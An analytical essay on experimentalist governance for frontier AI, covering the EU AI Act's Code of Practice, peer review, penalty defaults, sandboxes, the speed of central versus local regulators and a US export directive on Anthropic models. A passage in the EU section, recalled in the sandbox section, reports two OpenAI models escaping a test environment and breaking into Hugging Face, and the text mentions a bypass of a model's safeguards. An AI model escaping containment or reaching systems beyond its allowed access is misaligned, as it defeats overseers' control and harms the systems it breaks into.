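The method needs some agreement, but not too much, and the 2013 article describes a failure of each kind. In the 1990s, leaders of the International Labour Organization tried to reform its ineffective system of detailed conventions and expert reviews, but employers' associations and trade unions, which each had a veto, could not agree on concrete policies and refused to let other groups speak for workers. A poverty reduction program run by international financial institutions had the opposite problem. Officials were convinced they already knew the solution, so they had little interest in what countries reported, and local participation became a formality.

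De Búrca and colleagues call such cases pseudo-experimentalist and warn against counting their poor performance as evidence against the theory. That is reasonable if an observer could have seen the missing condition beforehand. If observers identify it only afterward, no failure can count against experimentalism. Definitions of polycentric governance that require good results have the same defect.

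The condition about basic principles comes with a warning that matters for frontier AI. According to the 2014 article, experimentalism is unlikely to thrive when there is substantial conflict over who gains and loses, penalty defaults are missing or ineffective, and the potential costs of unsatisfactory responses are "high and irreversible". The article joins these circumstances with "and", so the warning applies most clearly where all three are present. It doesn't exclude every dangerous technology, since Dorf and Sabel's examples include nuclear power, where an accident could do lasting damage but the US regulator can order a plant to close.

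The 2013 article was stricter in requiring that the issue not be a matter of high politics, in which governments control the decisions directly, uncertainty comes from their strategic moves against each other, and errors do great harm. Its example was Cold War nuclear arms control, which the superpowers managed through detailed treaties with monitoring. The 2014 article replaced this condition with the one about reluctant parties.

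In 2011, Sabel and Zeitlin claimed a wider scope for experimentalist governance, writing that its success does not depend on a "narrow set" of favorable conditions. They supported this by describing seven ways experimentalist arrangements can emerge across borders. For example, the Forest Stewardship Council began certifying sustainable forestry in the 1990s, after governments had failed to agree on an international convention. American companies agreed to follow a version of the EU's data privacy rules to do business there, and their own practices later influenced debate about revising those rules.

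These examples show that experimentalist arrangements can start in many ways, but not that they succeed in many circumstances. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledged that several were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how well they would work. Where failure would do great harm, it is safer to rely on the four conditions than on these examples.

### Hierarchy, power and democracy

Some scholars of the EU doubt that experimentalism is as new, or as free of hierarchy, as its supporters suggest. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, argued that the EU runs largely on negotiation and competition in the shadow of hierarchy, with hardly any networks that systematically involve private parties. The shadow of hierarchy is the pressure to cooperate when a higher authority could decide the matter itself. On this view, a penalty default looks like an ordinary threat of government action. Börzel (2012),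 in *Experimentalist governance in the EU*, questioned whether the concept was distinct from earlier ones, how common the practice was, and what effect it had on policy.

Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish the shadow of hierarchy from a penalty default by the quality of the authority's alternative. In the shadow of hierarchy, the authority could produce a nearly acceptable solution alone, and the parties bargain to improve on it. A penalty default, by contrast, is so unworkable that everyone wants to avoid it. They cite the Florence Forum, created in 1998, where regulators, ministries, electricity companies and consumer groups met twice a year to work out rules for a European electricity market. The European Commission sometimes broke a deadlock by threatening to use competition law. Competition law works case by case and after the fact, so it could not have supplied the detailed rules the market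 needed, but the participants feared its unpredictable consequences.

Their 2012 rejoinder, *Experimentalism in the EU*, ties the spread of experimentalist forms to a shift from ignorance to uncertainty in the problems governments face. The distinction supports their answer because an authority that is merely ignorant can consult somebody who knows the solution, but that is not enough if nobody has found it yet.

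The distinction fits the Florence case, but authority is still needed. The Commission's threats worked because it had legal powers. A very damaging penalty may also be hard to use, since an authority may hesitate to hurt everyone, and parties who expect this can keep stalling.

Formal procedures are also a poor guide to what happens in practice. *Architecture and policymaking*, a study of EU energy regulation, argues that officials can use the same procedures experimentally or hierarchically, depending on how uncertain they are and who holds power. A requirement for peer review therefore doesn't prove that anyone is experimenting. In *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021) describe one possible outcome in which the cycle succeeds in reducing uncertainty so much that ordinary hierarchy returns. This isn't necessarily a failure, because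 a regulator that has learned what works can require it. But *Architecture and policymaking* finds that uncertainty rises and falls in cycles, so a regulator that dismantles its review system may need it again.

Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, also objected that nobody can properly judge the method's contribution to democracy without paying more attention to elected representation. Voters cannot remove a panel of experts who review each other's work the way they can remove a government. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that each national administration must publicly justify its choices against those of other countries, which gives opposition parties and campaigners better material to contest those choices. They concede that this does not automatically produce democratic outcomes.

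Peer review can also go wrong when participants have something to gain from each other. De Búrca and colleagues acknowledge that outside groups may soften their criticism in return for access to decision-makers. This temptation is probably greatest where a few organizations control the access every reviewer needs, as frontier AI developers do.

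## Whether frontier AI has the review and sanctions that experimentalism needs

The European Union comes closest to an experimentalist cycle for frontier AI. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice lets them decide much of how to fulfill those duties, provided they report what they did. The later parts of the cycle are much weaker. Few bodies compare the reports, authorities have had little chance to revise the rules in response, and developers have only moderate reason to fear the consequences of not cooperating.

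### Goals and discretion

The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from frontier capabilities. The Act doesn't specify how in detail, so the Code describes one way. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code went through three drafts and appeared in July 2025, two months late. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that it creates no binding obligations of its own.

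The Code's safety chapter, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. It divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the one its model has reached. It also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, allows a safety margin, and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't reach that conclusion, it has committed not to proceed until it has reduced the risk.

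For example, one developer might set its risk threshold at the point where a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, while another developer might set it where the model could help a trained biologist make one. Both could satisfy the Code if they gave good enough reasons.

The Code's standards can also rise without an amendment. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at a given time, so a developer may have to improve because its competitors have. This resembles Dorf and Sabel's proposal that agencies base their standards on the best practice they can find. The weakness is that the companies under supervision also determine what counts as best practice, and the drafters expected there to be only 5 to 15 of them.

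The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to explain how their own measures satisfy it and may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

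### What developers report

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all relevant test results. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. The developer normally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

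Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident, has no deadline of its own. But if a near miss undermines the developer's case for a model, the developer must update its report on that model.

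In their first summer, these seemingly demanding duties did not give the EU early warning of a major incident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The law was part of the problem because it generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

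By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, which would take more staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the Office's safety unit.

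Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

### Who compares the results

Developers can't properly review each other's work, because they send their full reports to the AI Office in confidence and publish only summaries. The Code's signatories have a joint taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, but its stated purpose is to make sure they apply the Code coherently.

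The Office itself sees every signatory's report and could compare them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that comparing them is difficult because developers still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria. They decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive, and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices that would leave developers free to make them differently. An experimentalist system needs something like this because people can learn little from differences in practice that they cannot identify.

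EU member states compare their experience of overseeing AI, but mostly on matters other than frontier models. At a meeting of the AI Board in November 2026, they shared their experience with AI literacy, market surveillance, prohibited practices and regulatory sandboxes. They have less experience to share on frontier models because the AI Office supervises those centrally, and the office's natural peers are outside the EU.

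Most of these peers belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member.

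The network has also run joint tests, mainly to improve its members' methods. In one exercise, several institutes tested the same models in ten languages. They found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that automated grading still needed human checks. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. These tests bring the institutes closer to a common way of measuring risk, but developers don't have to respond to the findings, and governments can ignore them without giving a reason.

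The UN bodies are further from peer review. The 2025 resolution that created the scientific panel gave it 40 members and called for a yearly report that summarizes research without prescribing policy. It also created the dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance. The panel can help governments agree on the facts, but it has no right to see what developers tell the AI Office in confidence.

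None of these bodies both compares frontier developers' results across jurisdictions and can require a response. Some governments want a body that might do both. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The US government opposes international regulation, so such a body might have to start without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

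Private evaluators could provide some comparison sooner. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier developer to let several independent organizations work inside it. Developers would encourage these evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could also see which practices were unusually good or bad. But this access would be voluntary, and a company could ignore what the evaluators found.

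### Revising the rules

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Experience applying the rules is one of the accepted grounds for changing them, as experimentalism requires. But the Office can only invite signatories to sign the new text, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. A developer that dislikes a stricter version can therefore leave and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

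The drafters already knew that the Act's threshold for systemic risk might need revision. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the Act was adopted, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They recommended raising the threshold or taking capabilities into account. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates to the Code.

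Changes so far have come from other sources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives developers a checklist for deciding who is responsible for managing risk, based on legal interpretation and practice in other safety-critical industries. It does not change the Code's text. Legislators also amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk applications to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, and banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The New York Times attributed the Act's slow implementation partly to fears about competitiveness.

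Neither change is an example of authorities rewriting a frontier AI rule because developers' reports had revealed a better one. There has been little time for that to happen under the Code, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

Revision is more regular inside each company. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that its risks are no longer acceptable. It must also record what it changed and why. The developer may learn a good deal from this process, but other developers benefit only if someone shares those lessons with them.

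### Sandboxes

The AI Act has another experimental device, the regulatory sandbox, which began in financial technology. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it fully. Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants but isn't sure how discrimination law applies to it, while the regulator doesn't know how fair the software is. They can test it together and agree on the necessary checks. The company gets legal certainty, and the regulator can use what it learns in guidance for others. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

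This arrangement suits a product with a specific purpose and a limited group of users. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and a trial with a few hundred cooperative users would reveal little about what a determined criminal could do with it. Its dangerous capabilities also exist before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in an environment that was supposed to contain the models. Most sandboxes are also national, while the AI Office supervises frontier models and has the specialists to do so.

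The closest equivalent to a sandbox for a frontier model is staged release, in which the developer gives access to vetted users first and expands it as monitoring results come in. The Code lists this as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic did something similar when it restricted the release of Mythos. If a regulator watched the early stages and published what it learned, staged release would do much of what a sandbox does. It would also share the weaknesses of sandboxes, where the regulator works closely with the companies it supervises and governments may relax the conditions to attract investment.

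### Candidates for a penalty default

Each candidate has to pass two tests: whether developers dislike it enough to cooperate, and whether they believe that somebody would impose it.

EU fines are the most obvious candidate for the sanctions experimentalism needs. A developer with sales of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it might accept that for a few months' lead over its competitors. The threat is also not very credible yet. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects fines only after a long exchange in which the regulator identifies a risk and the developer can respond and reduce it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. The Commission had yet to decide whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical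 harm.

Losing access to the EU market would hurt far more. It is also close to a penalty default in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense, since it would be bad for everyone, including European businesses that depend on the model. That makes the Commission reluctant to use it and gives the US government a reason to retaliate. The threat is more credible against one developer than against all of them. If a single company refused to report, its European customers could switch to a competitor, but if the leading developers refused together, carrying out the threat would deprive Europe of most frontier models.

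Civil liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. Developers have reason to dislike it because they can't easily predict what a court will award. But victims must usually show that a particular model caused the harm, and cases take years. The largest disasters could also cost more than any company could pay. The threat is weaker still in Europe because, as Voss complained, the Commission has neglected the issue. Other members of the Parliament have, however, proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act. Liability also gives developers no special reason to join a review process unless the law rewards them for joining, for instance by reducing the damages owed by companies that reported fully.

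Licensing would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, or even before training it. CSIS recounts that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, which suggests that not all large developers fear it. It may even help them, because smaller competitors would struggle to get a license. Developers also had little reason to expect licensing in 2026. The strictest state bills had failed. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, a senior White House adviser spoke of making developers prove certain models safe before release, but the order that followed in June was voluntary. Developers have had somewhat more reason to take the threat of licensing seriously since November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI.

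The US export directive on two Anthropic models was a costly and credible sanction, but no shared process of reporting and review supported it. A sanction works as a penalty default only if companies know how they can cooperate to avoid it.

Withdrawal from the EU market comes closest to meeting both tests, but only when used against isolated companies. The milder pressure to sign the Code may matter more day to day, because companies that don't sign can expect more questions.

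### Experimentalism or the Brussels effect

Many supporters of the AI Act hoped for a Brussels effect, which is quite different from experimentalism. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world. Other governments may copy an EU law, and companies may apply it everywhere because separate products for Europe would cost too much. The EU's data protection law spread in both ways, and Bradford suggested in 2023 that its AI rules might do the same.

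Crum argues that the AI Act fits experimentalism better than earlier digital rules did. Those rules dealt with familiar concerns such as privacy, whereas the harms of AI are so uncertain that nobody has a finished standard to export. Companies can also adapt AI applications to each country more easily than they can divide up an internet platform. Apart from a few bans and disclosure rules, the Act mostly prescribes procedures. It also contains two rival strategies: national authorities supervise most high-risk applications, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum doubts that other countries would copy such an open-ended law, and expects the EU and other countries to learn equally from each other.

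The point about adapting products is weaker for frontier models. Crum expects a fragmented market, but the Code's drafters expected no more than 15 developers at this level. Each trains a model at great expense and sells it worldwide. Once a developer has tested its model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office, the results are just as useful in California. A company could still delay or limit a release in Europe, but it would have little reason to maintain two safety programs.

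The similar duties in EU and US texts look more like the result of mutual borrowing than the export of a European standard. Twenty leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, and CSIS finds that the state bills that became law mirror industry practice.

But experimentalism requires more than borrowing. Crum describes it as independent governments monitoring and learning from each other without a central rule-setter, which is looser than Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle of reporting, peer review and revision. By their standard, Crum shows that the Act leaves room for experimentalism but not that anyone is practicing it. The review due by July 2027 will be better evidence, because by then the AI Office will have many developers' reports to compare and a formal opportunity to change the Code in response.

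## Whether many bodies adapt faster than one

Supporters of decentralized oversight often say that it keeps up with technology better than a single authority can. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A small body can act sooner than a large one, because fewer people have to agree.
2. Other bodies copy the rules that work.
3. Each body drops the rules that fail, and a failed rule does limited harm because it applies in only one place.
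4. So the system as a whole reaches good rules sooner than a central authority would.

In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) describe traditional governance as slow, static and run by a few actors, and adaptive governance as fast, responsive to evidence and involving many actors. But they don't show that having more actors makes governance faster. Their remedy for rigid laws is binding minimum standards that officials keep revising, and a single agency could do this as well as many agencies could.

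Some evidence supports the claim that small bodies start sooner. California enacted a frontier AI law about a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one, while Congress has enacted none. Rules have also spread. By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted duties similar to those in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, according to CSIS.

The claim that bodies drop bad rules is weaker. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser point out in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that regulations are often hard to agree on, so institutions tend to leave them alone afterward, even when new evidence favors a change. This applies to state legislatures as much as to the European Commission. Ten legislatures can get stuck with ten outdated rules, although each rule would cover fewer people.

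### The first body, the typical body and the last

"Faster" could refer to the speed of the first body to act, the typical body, or the last body whose action is needed. As the number of bodies grows, some of these speeds can rise while others fall.

Suppose governments work independently, and each takes between 6 and 36 months to write a rule, with every length in between equally likely. One government takes 21 months on average. With *n* governments, the average wait is 6 + 30/(*n* + 1) months for the first rule and 6 + 30*n*/(*n* + 1) months for the last. Five governments would produce their first rule after an average of 11 months and their last after 31. With ten, the waits would be about 9 and 33 months. The average for each government would still be 21 months. These numbers are invented, but in general, adding independent bodies shortens the wait for the first response and lengthens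 the wait until all of them have responded.

Copying changes this result. If the other four governments adopt the first one's rule within six months, all five have it after 17 months on average, sooner than the single authority would. The speed argument therefore depends heavily on copying, above all by the governments least inclined to do it.

Whose speed matters depends on the task. If one institute invents a better test for dangerous capabilities and publishes it, everyone can use it, so the speed of the first body to adapt matters most. For incident reporting, the typical body's speed matters more, since each new reporting rule brings in more information. The last body's speed matters most when the aim is to prevent anyone from getting a capability.

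### Treaties and brittle institutions

The historical case against central bodies is mainly that they take a long time to create. Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force eleven years after negotiations began, and two rounds of tariff talks. The 1947 round took 8 months with 19 countries and cut tariffs by 26 percent. The later round took 91 months with 125 parties and cut them by 38 percent, so the pace fell from about 3.3 percentage points a month to 0.4. The number of parties explains only part of this slowdown, because the later round also dealt with services and intellectual property and founded the WTO.

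The Kyoto Protocol is an ambiguous example of central slowness. It could take effect only after ratification by enough rich countries to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States had refused, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it. Much of the delay came from waiting for the last government whose action was needed, and a collection of separate national laws would have had the same problem.

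Cihon and colleagues add two reasons to expect slow talks on AI. Negotiations on new technologies tend to drag when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and when governments know much less than other governments or industry. Both are true of AI. Meanwhile, leading companies and states can establish their own practices as the standard. Smaller groups of like-minded governments, working through informal institutions, may respond sooner.

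They also argue that central bodies are brittle once they exist. The features that make an institution powerful and stable can prevent it from responding to problems outside its original mission, so it "might break before it bends". A central body can also be captured, meaning that an industry gains undue influence over its overseer. One example is corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Because a central body handles many issues, its failure affects all of them, whereas a decentralized system fails completely only if every part fails at once.

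The risk of brittleness is a good warning about design but a weaker objection to centralization. As Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, brittleness depends far more on how an institution is built than on whether it is centralized. Its founders can schedule regular renegotiation, let it add new subjects one at a time, write its rules as broad principles, or include sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless somebody renews it.

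### The pace to match

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the 50 percent time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and put the doubling time at about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

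A rule might take 18 months to write and bring into force. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would double five times in that period and end up 32 times as long. A rule written for models that can complete one-hour tasks would take effect when models could complete 32-hour tasks. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow only about sixfold.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10 percent, growth over 18 months would be between 23-fold and 47-fold.

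A 32-fold longer horizon also doesn't mean 32 times as much ability, or danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This range is well below the level of current models, so it affects the early part of the trend more than the recent doublings. But a measure based on software is weak evidence about biological risk.

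Despite these reservations, even quick legislatures are not keeping pace. At the current rate, the year California needed after its veto corresponds to roughly a tenfold increase, and the two years that may pass between reviews of the EU's Code of Practice correspond to about a hundredfold increase. How quickly a rule goes out of date therefore depends heavily on its content. A rule that lists specific dangerous abilities needs constant amendment, whereas a duty to assess whatever a new model can do may stay useful for years. Both central and local bodies can write the more durable kind.

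### Five years in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it 35 months later, in March 2024. That was also about five doublings at the seven-month pace of those years.

The Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The technology changed so much during the negotiations that lawmakers had to add a new part to the law with duties for these models. Reuel and Undheim note that this was possible only because lawmakers were still negotiating. If the models had become widely used after enactment, the law might have been largely ineffective for them.

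The approved law phased in its duties over 6 to 36 months, and the AI Office could not enforce those on frontier models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that the Commission announced in late 2025 that it would revise the Act before all of it was in force, reportedly under heavy pressure from the Trump administration. The amendments moved some duties on high-risk applications to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser regard revision as a normal part of good regulation. But here officials postponed rules they had not yet applied, so they can't have learned from the results.

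Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law, although Parliament or the member states can object. The EU can also designate smaller models directly, as CSIS notes. This makes a common criticism, raised by Reuel and Undheim, less persuasive: that the threshold came without any provision for updating it. A central law can adapt fairly quickly where legislators have delegated the power to change it, though the Commission still has to use that power.

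### Five hours in Washington

US federal action in 2026 was much faster. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation added testing agreements with three more developers, bringing its total to five. President Trump postponed signing an order on vetting models because he worried it might weaken America's lead, then signed one less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

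That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyberattack capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. They met the August 1 deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the unpublished framework or when companies would start using it.

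Officials finished the framework four months after the restriction of Mythos, which is quick for a government. This was partly because the framework is not binding and has a narrow scope. It covers only cyber risks, and officials left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The effort was also not very centralized. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report on the White House's August meeting with developers, names three officials who were jointly leading the work and adds that nobody was in overall charge of AI oversight.

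The export directive of June 12 was far faster. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Tuesday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

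Commerce could move this fast because Congress had delegated the necessary power years earlier. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without the usual public notice and comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A state regulator with a similar power could be just as quick.

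The government sacrificed considerable care for speed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein relays the government's side from the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. No independent body examined these rival claims before the shutdown.

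The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government had not published the order or its reasons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so some observers suspected that officials were targeting the company.

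The government took much longer to reverse the decision than to make it. According to the think tank CEPA, the government lifted the ban after several weeks of uncertainty. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and called for clear public rules instead of shifting ad hoc orders.

The episode shows that central authorities can act quickly, but it is poor evidence that they adapt quickly. Other developers could infer from the directive only that the government might act, not what would make their own models acceptable. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

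Acting before a full review can still make sense, because a mistaken release might do irreversible damage, while customers and the company would lose only some weeks of use from a mistaken suspension. Congress could allow emergency suspensions that lapse after two weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and a court agrees. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

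### When the slowest jurisdiction decides

A fast response by the first body to act gives little protection if any one developer can cause the harm. Withholding a dangerous capability is a weakest-link problem for governments as well as developers. If four governments quickly ban the release of models with that capability and a fifth does nothing for three years, a developer in the fifth country can still expose people everywhere.

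The small number of frontier developers makes this problem easier in one respect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a single state law can bind most of the leading American developers. The first body to regulate them may be nearly the only one needed. Chinese developers are harder to reach. The EU can keep their models off its market, but it can't stop them from training a model or putting it online in China. An American federal regulator would have the same difficulty.

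Central action also has gaps. The White House's August framework for vetting AI models exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the framework left out the models for which a check before release matters most.

Only an agreement that includes both the United States and China could close the gap between jurisdictions. It might take less time than a trade round with 125 parties, because very few governments have frontier developers to restrain. But those few have the most to lose from restraint, a condition that Cihon and colleagues associate with slow talks.

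Defenders of decentralization reply that the alternative is often no central rule. In the invented example above, a single authority that took 21 months would protect everyone sooner than five governments whose last rule took 31, but only if it got the power to act. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by the end of November 2026, and waiting for one would have left developers without the duties that California now imposes and New York will impose from January 2027.

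This reply is convincing for harms that rules can reduce even when they cover only some developers, such as accidents inside a company, because each developer that takes more care lowers the total risk. It is much less convincing for a capability that a single release makes available to everyone, because early rules in some places can only delay that release.

The argument also depends on early local rules not delaying a better central one, and they may even speed it up. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested that states such as California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, and that Congress then adopt the result as the national standard. CSIS likewise thinks that building on state laws could speed up federal legislation. But Congress would then be copying the laws that states had passed, which don't include their strictest proposals.

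## Whether differing state and national laws work as experiments

Congress would gain most from copying state laws if the states had already found out which rules work. Americans have long expected states to do this. In 1932, when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that one courageous state could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Court has since adopted the image, including in a 2015 ruling that the legal scholars Wiseman and Owen cite. According to Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007), lawyers have relied on the laboratory image to defend state control over matters as different as medical marijuana and jury procedure.

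Two different laws don't make an experiment by themselves. Suppose one state requires motorcyclists to wear helmets and its neighbor does not. People can learn from the difference if five conditions hold:

1. **The rules differ** in a way that could affect safety.
2. **Behavior differs with the rules.** More riders wear helmets in the first state.
3. **Somebody measures the outcomes**, such as deaths per million miles.
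4. **The comparison is fair.** The two states have similar roads and riders, or researchers can allow for the differences.
5. **Revision follows the results.** If helmets save lives, the second state changes its law.

State health insurance reform came fairly close to working as an experiment. Massachusetts could extend coverage to nearly all its residents without changing anyone's insurance in Texas, and surveys could count the uninsured in both states. Andrews (2015) describes how President Obama and Democrats in Congress later built national reform on elements of the Massachusetts system, the most successful state approach at the time.

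### Why states wait, and why they may run the wrong trials

Brandeis took it for granted that some state would be courageous. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, gave a reason to expect few volunteers:

1. A governor who wants to be reelected can keep a familiar policy or try a new one that may fail.
2. If the new policy fails, voters blame the governor.
3. If it succeeds, other governors can copy it without having taken the risk.
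4. Each governor therefore prefers to let another state go first, and the country gets fewer trials than it would benefit from.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) found that even the states that do experiment may choose trials of little use to anyone else. The paper's model has two states and three stages. In the first stage, each state picks a policy from a range, such as a health reform that relies more or less on markets. Each state has a favorite point on the range and values policies less the further they are from it. In the second stage, each state decides whether to pay *k* for an experiment that succeeds with probability *p*. A success makes the policy worth 1 more to any state that uses it. In the third stage, both states see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's.

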